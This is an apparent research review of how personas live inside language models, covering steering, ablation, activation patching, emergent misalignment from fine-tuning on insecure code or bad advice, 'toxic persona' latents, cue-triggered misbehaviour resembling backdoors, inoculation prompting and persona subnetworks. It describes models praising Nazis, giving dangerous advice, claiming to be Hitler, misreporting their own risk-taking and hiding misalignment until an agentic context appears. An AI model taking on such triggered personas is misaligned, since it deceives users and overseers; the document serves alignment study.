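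This result concerns only exact matches, so it does not by itself refute the second premise. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that any two different prompts almost surely produce different states. Two persona prompts that differ only by a comma would therefore also fail to match, but that would not show that they work by different mechanisms. How close a steered state comes to a prompted one is more relevant. Mishra and colleagues searched for prompts that reproduced the steered activations in three models, both by working backwards from the activations and by filling the prompt with examples. The remaining distances were large, though a better search might find closer prompts.

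### A readable trace is not a cause

A stronger test is to give the model a persona prompt and remove the direction during the run. For a direction v of length 1, this means

h ← h − (h · v) v

If the persona survives, the model could manage without that direction.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) studies directions that represent truth, not a persona vector. A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The probe readings for these statements also moved towards "true". Both results would be expected if the persona changed what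 the model treats as true and that change produced the answers.

Yet removing the truth directions weakened the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 60%, reducing that increase by 13% would still have left the share at about 53%.

The probe reading changes with the persona, so it can be used to identify the persona, but it contributes little to the answer, even when the two are closely correlated. At the position where the model gives its answer, a truth probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

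Ghosh infers that some other feature at the answer position is responsible, but is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect. The results also cover only linear probes. A network might store the same information in several places and use a second copy when the first is removed, so a small loss after removal doesn't prove that the model normally ignores the direction.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, identify a candidate for the missing feature. They gave models historical characters to play and compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart was nearly perpendicular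 to the truth probe. What a character would endorse therefore seems to have its own direction, and one could repeat Ghosh's experiment with that direction removed.

Removing a direction sometimes changes behaviour substantially. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a fine-tuned model gave broadly misaligned answers about 21% of the time. Removing the model's own persona direction cut this to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing a direction from a model with different fine-tuning didn't eliminate the behaviour either. So roughly half of this model's misaligned behaviour depended on its persona direction. But fine-tuning produced this persona by changing the weights, and a persona that comes from a prompt may work differently.

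### Tracing a persona prompt through the network

Activation patching doesn't require a direction in advance because it starts from the prompt. Like the tests of task vectors, it copies activations from one run into another. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for prompts that contain clues about who the user is. The model is given the same question twice, once with a text containing these clues (the identity run) and once with a neutral text. The method then copies the last token's activations from the identity run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. How far each copy moves the output towards that of the identity run shows where information about the identity affects the answer. Using only the last token avoids having to line up two texts of different lengths.

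*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used activation patching on prompts that assign the model an identity. For all ten pairs of identities, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11. In the first MLP, replacing the activations at the identity word alone had nearly the same effect as replacing them at every token. The paper proposes that the early MLPs turn the word into a detailed representation of that kind of person, which the middle attention heads then use. Eight heads pushed the output strongly towards the new identity and four pushed against it.

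*Steering at the Source* went further by disabling the heads it had located. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction of the persona vector in the residual stream changes sharply at layer 20 and then stays stable. Three heads in that layer contribute most to it. While a prompt asked for the persona, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the main heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, one after another. The trait score fell steeply, whereas zeroing random heads caused no such drop. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable, and zeroing the heads in layer 20 didn't reduce the model's ability to follow instructions.

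This is good evidence that a prompted persona depends on the heads that contribute most to the persona vector, so it supports the second premise more directly than steering does. However, zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, not just one direction. The heads might carry the prompt's instructions about manner to the answer, while the knowledge of how to be evil or funny is stored elsewhere.

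The same three heads also ranked highest for all six personas. Similarly, three heads in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B served every persona. They are therefore shared machinery for expressing personas, which counts against a separate component for each one. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, such heads appeared in several layers. (Whether particular weights belong to particular personas is the subject of a later section.)

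### What a steered model says and what it does

Someone who becomes reckless should describe themselves as more reckless and also take more risks. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering changes self-description and risk-taking together. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. Two tasks measured behaviour. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over when a losing card would end the round, and in the other it decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. Two questionnaires collected self-reports, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks.

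The researchers extracted directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. Two methods used instructions for the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Two compared situations in which the model itself chose more or less risk, without using any descriptions. Three used descriptions of a risk-taker, and one of these followed the standard procedure for persona vectors. The last two used profiles based on the Big Five personality traits that did not mention risk.

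The researchers added each direction at the same layers and strength in both the tasks and the questionnaires, then compared its effects with those of eight random directions. The table gives median effects, measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. An effect counted only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
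|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations with a task. Making them stronger didn't help on the tasks. Directions from the model's own choices passed in all 16 combinations with a task but had little effect on the questionnaires. Their effect on behaviour was also narrow. A direction built from one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other, so one that made a model turn over more cards barely made it pump the balloon further.

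A direction derived from task instructions seemed to change both what the model said and what it did, but it might simply make the model choose larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the direction that aligned with quantities, answer formats and other surface cues, only 32% of its effect on choices remained. Directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

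They also combined a direction that moved choices with one that moved self-reports on a questionnaire. When both pointed towards more risk or both towards less, the choices and answers moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the choices and answers moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a steered model can describe itself as more cautious while it gambles more.

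For risk-taking in these models, the third premise is false. The fault could lie with the direction or with the persona. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar ordering of methods when they used prompts instead of vectors, so the descriptions may have had little effect on the model's choices either way. If so, the direction faithfully reproduced a persona that mostly affected what the model said. People are also inconsistent about risk across areas of life, so a realistic character who likes climbing may still bet cautiously.

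The study covers only one trait and single decisions, and other directions do affect what a model does. For instance, steering a model towards the Assistant greatly reduced its compliance with harmful requests, and writing a harmful answer is as much an action as a description.

A character's beliefs can also differ from its statements. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model to speak as Darwin, and it asserted that light travels through the aether. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model stayed in character but withdrew most of the claim, saying the question was beyond Darwin's competence. A test of whether a direction changes beliefs should therefore also check whether the model defends what it asserts and reasons from it.

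### A test of all three premises

None of these experiments tests all three premises on one persona. A historical character would be a good choice, because there is a record of what people believed at the time. One could compare a physician of 1500 with a modern nurse as follows:

1. Prompt the model to play each character. Measure its manner, its beliefs and its actions, for example by having it treat simulated patients. Keep only the measures that the prompts themselves change, since a direction can't be expected to do more than the persona does.
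2. Extract the direction between the two characters from interview answers about everyday life, with nothing about medicine or astronomy.
3. Add the direction without a persona prompt, matching the strength that the prompt produces at each token. Manner, beliefs and treatments should all move towards the physician's in about the same proportions as under the prompt. Random directions, directions from shuffled labels and directions for other characters should not have this effect.
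4. Restore the physician prompt, in new wording. At each token, replace the activations' component along the direction with its value for the same text under the nurse prompt. The model should now answer and act like the nurse, despite the prompt. Make the opposite swap as well.

Swapping the component between two characters is better than removing it, because both values occur when the model plays a character normally. If adding the direction works but swapping has no effect, the direction can produce the persona but the model doesn't depend on it. If the physician starts to speak like a nurse but still bleeds his patients, the direction controls only speech. If swapping changes every trait, whichever character the model starts with, the component controls the difference between these two characters. Showing that each character also has a component of its own would still require a double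 dissociation.

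## Fine-tuning that switches a model's character, everywhere or in one context

Fine-tuning can change a model's character without any persona prompt or steering vector. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives its rate in the original study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a larger set of 48. Training on the same code caused almost no broad misalignment when the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course.

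A model can't learn from Python code what a malicious person would say about dictators or medicine, so it must already have known. Fine-tuning apparently made it use that knowledge in its own answers. However, the training answers usually come from another language model told to answer badly, and their wording might carry traces of a malicious character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested training that conveys much less information. They had the reasoning model o3-mini write its own answers and gave it only a score that rewarded bad ones. It also became broadly misaligned.

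The change to the weights can also be small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to misalign a model. But even such an adapter has thousands of parameters, enough to specify a new character in detail, so the better argument that fine-tuning selects an existing character is that the training data contain so little information about the resulting behaviour.

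### Finding the persona latents

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text. This gave 2.1 million learned directions, or latents, of which 64 are active at each token.
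2. They ran the chat model on 44 questions that tend to expose misalignment, both before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and measured how much each latent's average activation rose.
3. They kept the 1,000 latents that rose most, added each one to the original model at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and settled on the ten with the strongest effects.

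Adding the strongest latent, named the "toxic persona" latent, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also became more active in every misaligned model examined, and the size of the increase perfectly separated these models from the well-behaved ones.

Another experiment suggests why training on bad advice turns this latent up. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the latent and measured the loss on the training answers. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice, so turning up the latent alone can make the bad answers more probable.

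The method is biased toward the conclusion that fine-tuning reuses directions already in the base model. An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe a change only in terms of the directions it learned from that model, so it would miss a new direction created by fine-tuning. The steering results don't have this problem, because they show that an existing direction is enough to make the original model misaligned.

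*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. About 20% of the latents selected for steering caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to put an assistant into an evil or uncensored mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Latents drawn at random from those whose activation had changed most almost never caused misalignment, so a large change isn't enough to identify a cause.

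### How easily the change reverses

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens an existing character, a little more training should weaken it again. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, this time on secure code. After 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. (Their summary table lists 200 examples for full suppression.) When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned after 35 steps.

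This reversal is incomplete, since some bad behaviours on a broader set of tests hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still had a more active toxic persona latent than the original model, and it wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code.

Response length may also exaggerate how fast a model recovers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and found that 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Their evidence comes mainly from one model and one kind of advice, but GPT-4o's quick recovery would be more convincing if it persisted with matched lengths.

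A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the latents that became less active during bad-advice training. The latent whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of every assistant reply and on explanatory writing that resembles ChatGPT's. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. But subtracting latents of this kind from the original model often caused little misalignment, so losing the default character, which the Assistant Axis also measures, doesn't seem to be enough to make a model malicious.

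### A character or a trait

Wang and colleagues interpret the toxic persona latent as a simulated character with consistent traits. In pretraining text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious people. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to become a character who ignores the rules. In 93% of random pairs containing one jailbreak of this kind and one of another kind, the latent's peak activation is higher on the character jailbreak. The steered model writes like a comically evil character. After training that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

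All of this would also fit a single trait that such characters share, such as enjoying cruelty, but a persona needs more than one trait. Adding the latent made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but didn't make it state more falsehoods. The latent could still represent a character, since a villain can be well informed, but it can't by itself explain models that also get facts wrong. Other latents did increase factual errors, including one for satire. Six of the other nine top latents relate at least loosely to sarcasm.

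Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found a latent that looks more like a tone than a character. They studied one model that had become malicious and another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent had the strongest effect in both, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It responds to heated political writing, and steering with it produces provocative, extreme language. Malicious and flattering characters can both use such language, though they have little else in common.

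Misaligned models don't all seem to have the same character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ substantially in which kinds they show. Wang and colleagues saw similar differences between training sets, and none of the patterns matched the effect of any single latent. In Gemma 2, Vetter and colleagues found that one latent produced dreams of world domination, another rules about how men and women should behave, and a third calls for mass mobilisation. So a misaligned model's character seems to come from a mixture of tones and traits that fine-tuning strengthens, and the mixture depends on the training data.

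### Whether answering badly is simply easier to learn

Another explanation is that the model learns a general habit rather than a character. If every training example is bad medical advice, the model could learn to answer badly only when the topic is medicine, or to answer badly on any topic. Both fit the data, but the general habit may be easier to learn because it has no condition attached. Soligo, Turner and colleagues have worked on this explanation. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning.

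Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the training schedule on one dataset (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, but it doesn't show whether that solution is a malicious persona.

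Nadaf tried to block the general solution. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a few directions for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The four sets of directions overlapped strongly, with a score of 0.513 compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from the residual stream throughout training. None of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% with random directions removed. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

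The directions therefore existed before the fine-tuning and are needed for misalignment to develop. But recklessness is a single trait, and a direction for reckless speakers could equally be described as a direction for bad advice. The model trained without these directions also stopped giving bad advice on the subject of its training. This could be because giving reckless advice is part of being that character, as the persona account holds, or because Nadaf removed the ability to answer badly. Nadaf scored both the narrow and the broad behaviour on the same scale of alignment, so the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

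The style of the bad answers in training should affect a model's other answers much more if the model infers a character from them than if it only learns to answer badly. Wang and colleagues compared training on obviously wrong advice with training on subtly wrong advice. Models trained on the obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers to other questions, and a latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. This favours the persona account, although the comparison used only one training run per dataset.

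In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on either incorrect advice or openly evil answers to the same kinds of question. Incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment by their strict measure, while evil answers caused much more. The evil answers also moved activations much further along the persona vector for evil, and the training examples that moved them furthest led to the strongest evil behaviour. But the evil answers showed malice directly, so it is less surprising that the models learned it.

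A better comparison would use answers that are equally harmful but come from different characters. One set could come from a kind, confident doctor with outdated beliefs, and the other from a doctor who wants to hurt patients. The persona account predicts that training on the first set would make a model well-meaning but wrong about law and finance, and only training on the second would make it malicious. If both sets made the model equally malicious, a general direction for bad answers would explain the result better.

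### Models that misbehave only on cue

In ordinary emergent misalignment, fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour in many contexts, so the prompt doesn't need a particular cue to select the new character. Experimenters can also train a model to change character only when a cue is present, in which case they know in advance which cue triggers the change.

Su and colleagues used fine-tuning to make a bad character appear only after a short cue. They trained on 500 examples with the cue before the request and an answer in that character, and 500 examples with the same requests, no cue and good answers. They made separate switches for evil, flattery and making things up. The cue sharply raised the trained trait while the other traits stayed low, and without the cue all traits stayed near their normal levels. The projection onto the evil persona vector followed the same pattern.

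The good examples might have taught the models to treat the two cases differently. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained models only on harmful advice, with the same harmless formatting instruction in every training request. Saxena then asked them eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training, with and without that instruction. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

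| Training data | Cue | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | absent | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Medical advice | present | 22.8% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Financial advice | absent | 16.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Financial advice | present | 40.0% | 21.3% | 32.5% |
| Extreme sports | absent | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Extreme sports | present | 25.0% | 8.8% | 26.3% |

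The medical results count against the claim that the most general solution is always the easiest. Every training example had the cue, so a model that answered every prompt badly, with or without the cue, would have fitted the data perfectly. Instead, the models gave bad answers on other subjects too, but hardly ever without the cue. One possible reason is that each bad answer also opened with a formatting marker. The models may have learned to answer badly after writing that marker, whatever the question.

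After training on bad financial advice, much of the misalignment appeared without the cue. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are so common that the model can't easily confine the bad advice to one context. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how common the ideas were.

Rewording the cue weakened its effect but did not remove it. In Qwen, two paraphrases gave 11.2% and 10.0%, against 21.8% for the original instruction. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the cue's meaning, but a model that responded to a few familiar words would give much the same results. The paraphrases contained the same formatting markers, and in a similar test with a stock phrase, the variants kept some of the original words.

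Fine-tuning can also create a cue that nobody planned. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and good answers to ordinary requests, then tested them on general questions. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as code, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the cue raised the rate from at most 2.1% to 31.2%. The misaligned answers went well beyond bad coding and covered the same broad range of bad behaviour as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

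Training on good answers afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o's rate with the cue was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues also describe Anthropic research in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a misaligned model safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

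These results may explain why, in the earlier experiments on GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code can look aligned in ordinary tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembles the training data. The latent's increased activity might therefore be a sign of a character that ordinary questions don't bring out, but confirming this would require measuring the latent and this kind of misbehavior in the same model.

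### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses a cue to keep an unwanted trait out of a model's normal behaviour. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction to show the trait, or one that makes it seem acceptable, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that the instruction already makes the model more likely to show the trait, so the training examples put less pressure on the model to change in general. Only instructions with a suitable meaning work. Nadaf found some support for this in the first training step, where such an instruction reduced the push towards broad misalignment, while a scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth of the effect.

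The method can work well by ordinary measures. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. But *Inoculation Prompting* suggests that the model may learn to show the trait only when the context contains a trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions for those 90 answers shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler on 31% of test questions in that format. When training included an inoculating instruction about role-play, the model almost never did so in nine of ten training runs. When the test also included the instruction, the rate was close to 100%.

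Other instructions had a similar effect, including one to be funny in role-play and one *never* to take on unexpected characters. With the instruction to be funny, the rate was 0% in some training runs and 90% in others. With a different inoculating instruction, the persona leaked much less, and only prompts very close to that instruction brought it back. The effect of the instruction never to take on unexpected characters is hard to explain if the model responds only to meaning, so shared words or a shared topic probably matter too.

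Restoring the instruction made nearly every model call itself Hitler, but the share of misaligned answers to general questions rose only from 6% to 13%. A test that only asked the model who it was would have greatly overestimated how much of the character had returned.

Training a model on its own answers reduced the leakage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculating instruction that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 itself had written the training answers, restoring the instruction made 11.6% of its answers to general questions misaligned, and instructions with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no effect. When another model had written the training answers, the rate under the original instruction was 21.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it was 3.1% under the instruction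 with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

These cues are good examples of selection. They are too short to describe such varied behaviour, and a formatting instruction doesn't mention malice, so the behaviour must come from the weights. Dubiński and colleagues also found that several harmless system prompts caused misalignment in models trained on insecure code with an inoculating instruction, but not in GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning or in a version trained on secure code. One cue works across many unrelated questions, as a key should, although similar cues often work too.

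In these experiments, fine-tuning formed the link between cue and behaviour, so they don't show that pretraining creates keys like these. They also don't show that the cued character has its own part of the network. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues (2026) on triggers that switch a model's language. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language, so the trigger seems to use existing circuits rather than a separate module.

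## Whether different personas use different weights

If a persona had its own weights, deleting them would remove only that persona, and keeping little else would produce that persona every time. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the second prediction in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They used text written in a persona's style to choose which of a model's weights to keep, and set the rest to zero (60% of all weights in several tests). The remaining subnetwork tended to answer in that persona without a prompt. They conclude that pretrained models already contain a subnetwork for each persona.

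### How the masks work

Their basic method, Wanda, comes from research on shrinking models and needs no training:

1. Run the model on 128 texts in the persona's manner. For each input j to a weight matrix, record A_j, the average size of the activation there.
2. Give the weight from input j to output i the score S_ij = |w_ij| × A_j.
3. In each row of the matrix, which holds the weights for one output, keep the highest-scoring share and set the others to zero.

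Suppose a row has five weights and the mask keeps two of them.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average activation, introvert text | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score, introvert | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.2 |
| Average activation, extravert text | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Score, extravert | **0.9** | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

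The introvert mask keeps the first and fourth weights, and the extravert mask keeps the first and third. The masks differ only in weights near the cut-off, because almost any text would lead to keeping the first weight and dropping the last. If all five inputs are 1, the output is 1.0 with the full row, 1.3 with the introvert mask and 1.4 with the extravert mask. In this example, pruning changes the output much more than the choice of persona does.

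The persona's text affects the mask only through these averages, so the mask can't store the persona's answers. If the masked model takes on the persona, the information about how such a person talks must come mostly from the weights, which would be evidence of selection. But a mask changes the weights, so it isn't a context, and the full model may use different weights when prompted to adopt the same persona.

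### What the masked models did

One test measured how often the model picked the answer that fitted the target behaviour from a pair of answers. The table gives the results for Llama-2-13B. The contrastive masks favour weights whose inputs differ most between the target persona and its opposite, and the second version also uses a different scoring rule.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
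|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% |
| Prompt with retrieved examples | 45.5% | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Basic mask | 51.5% | 54.5% | 89.0% |
| Contrastive mask | 54.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
| Contrastive mask, second rule | 56.5% | 64.5% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.0% | 71.0% | 97.5% |

On power-seeking, the best mask closed two-thirds of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. But each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Every score is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests the test had 200 questions, and guessing on that many would usually score between 43% and 57%. The hallucination result is far outside that range.

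Prompting is also a weak baseline here because this version of Llama had only been pretrained, not trained to follow instructions. Masks worked slightly better on the instruction-tuned version, reaching 70.5% on wealth-seeking, but Ye and colleagues give no prompting score for that model.

Masks also outperformed prompts at choosing replies for characters from scripts such as *Friends* and *Sherlock*, by about 6 to 23 points with Llama-2-13B. However, the paper lists the same five prompting scores, to two decimal places, for Llama-3-8B, so one set is probably a copying error.

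The tests with Myers-Briggs types are better evidence that the persona's text matters. These types combine four choices: introversion or extraversion (I or E), intuition or sensing (N or S), feeling or thinking (F or T), and judging or perceiving (J or P). With the second scoring rule and 60% of the weights removed, the masks produced the intended type 75% of the time, which would be 12 of the 16 types. The basic method's rate was 44% with 60% of the weights removed and 69% with 40% removed.

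Llama-3-8B normally answered the questionnaire as an ENFJ, but with the INFP mask it scored 15 for perceiving and 4 for judging. To find the layers responsible, Ye and colleagues then restored one weight matrix at a time and left the rest of the mask in place. Restoring an MLP matrix in layer 3 changed the scores to 6 and 13, and restoring one in layer 25 changed them to 9 and 10. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer made little difference.

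They take this as proof that the INFP subnetwork is a causal pathway inside the model. But the experiment restored weights that the mask had removed, so it shows that removing those weights mattered and does not test the weights inside the subnetwork. Restoring the same matrices under other types' masks would show whether their effect is specific to INFP.

### How much the masks have in common

The masks for opposite types are almost the same. On average, they differ at 1.34% of positions for introversion and extraversion, 1.08% for feeling and thinking, and about 0.75% for each of the other two pairs. Each mask in this comparison keeps 40% of the weights, so two independent random masks would differ at 48% of positions. Even with a 1.34% difference, the introvert mask shares about 98% of the weights it keeps with the extravert mask. As in the example row, the weights they don't share should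 mostly be close to the cut-off, so the method scores them among the least important weights kept.

A difference this small can still affect behaviour. In one set of results, the model favoured introversion by 9 points with the INFP mask and extraversion by 3 with the ENFJ mask. If types have their own weights, these are few compared with the weights that nearly all types share. When Ye and colleagues combined parts of an introversion mask and a thinking mask, the model moved towards both traits, as it would if the masks adjusted a few tendencies.

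The activations are consistent with this. At layer 25, the INFJ and INFP versions of the model had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each other, but each had a similarity of only 0.44 with the unmasked model. So most of a mask's effect on the activations was the same for both types. This pair probably understates how much the effects of masks differ between types, because Ye and colleagues chose it to illustrate a failure in which the model didn't switch properly from one type to the other. They don't report the similarity between types that did switch.

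The contrastive masks overlap much less, but the method itself reduces the overlap. After selecting weights for the power-seeking persona, it excludes them from the mask for the power-rejecting persona. A lack of overlap between these masks is therefore not evidence that the model uses different weights for the two personas.

The overlap between the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. The two masks shared 40% of their combined weights under the basic method and 24% under the second scoring rule, which Ye and colleagues describe as a moderate shared core. By the same measure, the masks for introversion and extraversion overlap by about 97%, and two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights overlap by 25%. Two similar personas should not share so much less than two opposite ones. Perhaps the two measurements involved different amounts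 of pruning or different sets of weights.

### The missing control

Removing 60% of a model's weights could change how it answers, regardless of which text was used to choose those weights. When asked whether profit is a company's most important goal, the prompted Llama agreed but added qualifications, while the models with basic masks simply said yes. A pruned model that qualified its answers less would look more power-hungry on such questions. Ruling this out would require comparisons with masks of the same size, one made from neutral text, such as encyclopaedia articles, and another from a different persona's text.

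Neither the paper nor its appendices report scores on these questions for a neutral mask, a random mask or the unmasked model without a prompt. The Myers-Briggs results are a partial substitute, because the masks for different types gave different results on the same questionnaire. Ye and colleagues also found that accuracy on the *Sherlock* questions rose from 40% with 5 samples of persona text to 51% with 100, but more text of any kind might give a better estimate of which weights matter.

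The closest thing to a mismatched control is an appendix experiment that pairs wealth-seeking with power-seeking instead of wealth-rejecting. On the wealth questions, the basic mask for Llama-3-8B scored 64% in the original pairing and 56% in the new one. The basic method doesn't use the second persona, so the change in pairing shouldn't affect its score. The 56% may come from a mask made with power-seeking text. If so, matching the text to the test raises the score by 8 points, but Ye and colleagues don't describe the 56% that way.

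Even a mask that passed these controls wouldn't show that the full model depends on those weights when a prompt asks for the persona. One could test this by deleting only the weights in the INFP mask but not the ENFJ mask, or the reverse, then prompting the model for each type and looking for a double dissociation.

### Skill neurons

For tasks, there is older evidence of this kind at the level of neurons. An MLP neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation a_n, and adds a fixed vector w_n multiplied by that number:

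MLP(h) = Σ_n a_n(h) w_n

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, trained soft prompts for seven classification tasks on RoBERTa-base, a small model in which every position can attend to every other. The text therefore affects the activations at the soft prompt. The researchers recorded each neuron's average activation there, then used the neuron alone as a classifier, with an activation above its average meaning one label and below it the other. The best neuron classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its soft prompt.

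Adding random noise to the activations of these "skill neurons" reduced accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets much more than adding it to random neurons did. Disturbing neurons found with other sentiment datasets also reduced accuracy more than disturbing neurons found with datasets for other kinds of task. In another test, only the top 2% of neurons in the upper nine layers could vary, and the rest were fixed at their average activations. Accuracy fell by at most 6.8 points, although training soft prompts on the pruned model may have made up for some of the damage.

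Wang and colleagues also tested random vectors as the prompt, a control that many studies of soft prompts lack. The best neuron in the pretrained model still classified film reviews correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% in a model with random weights. So the skill neurons came mostly from pretraining.

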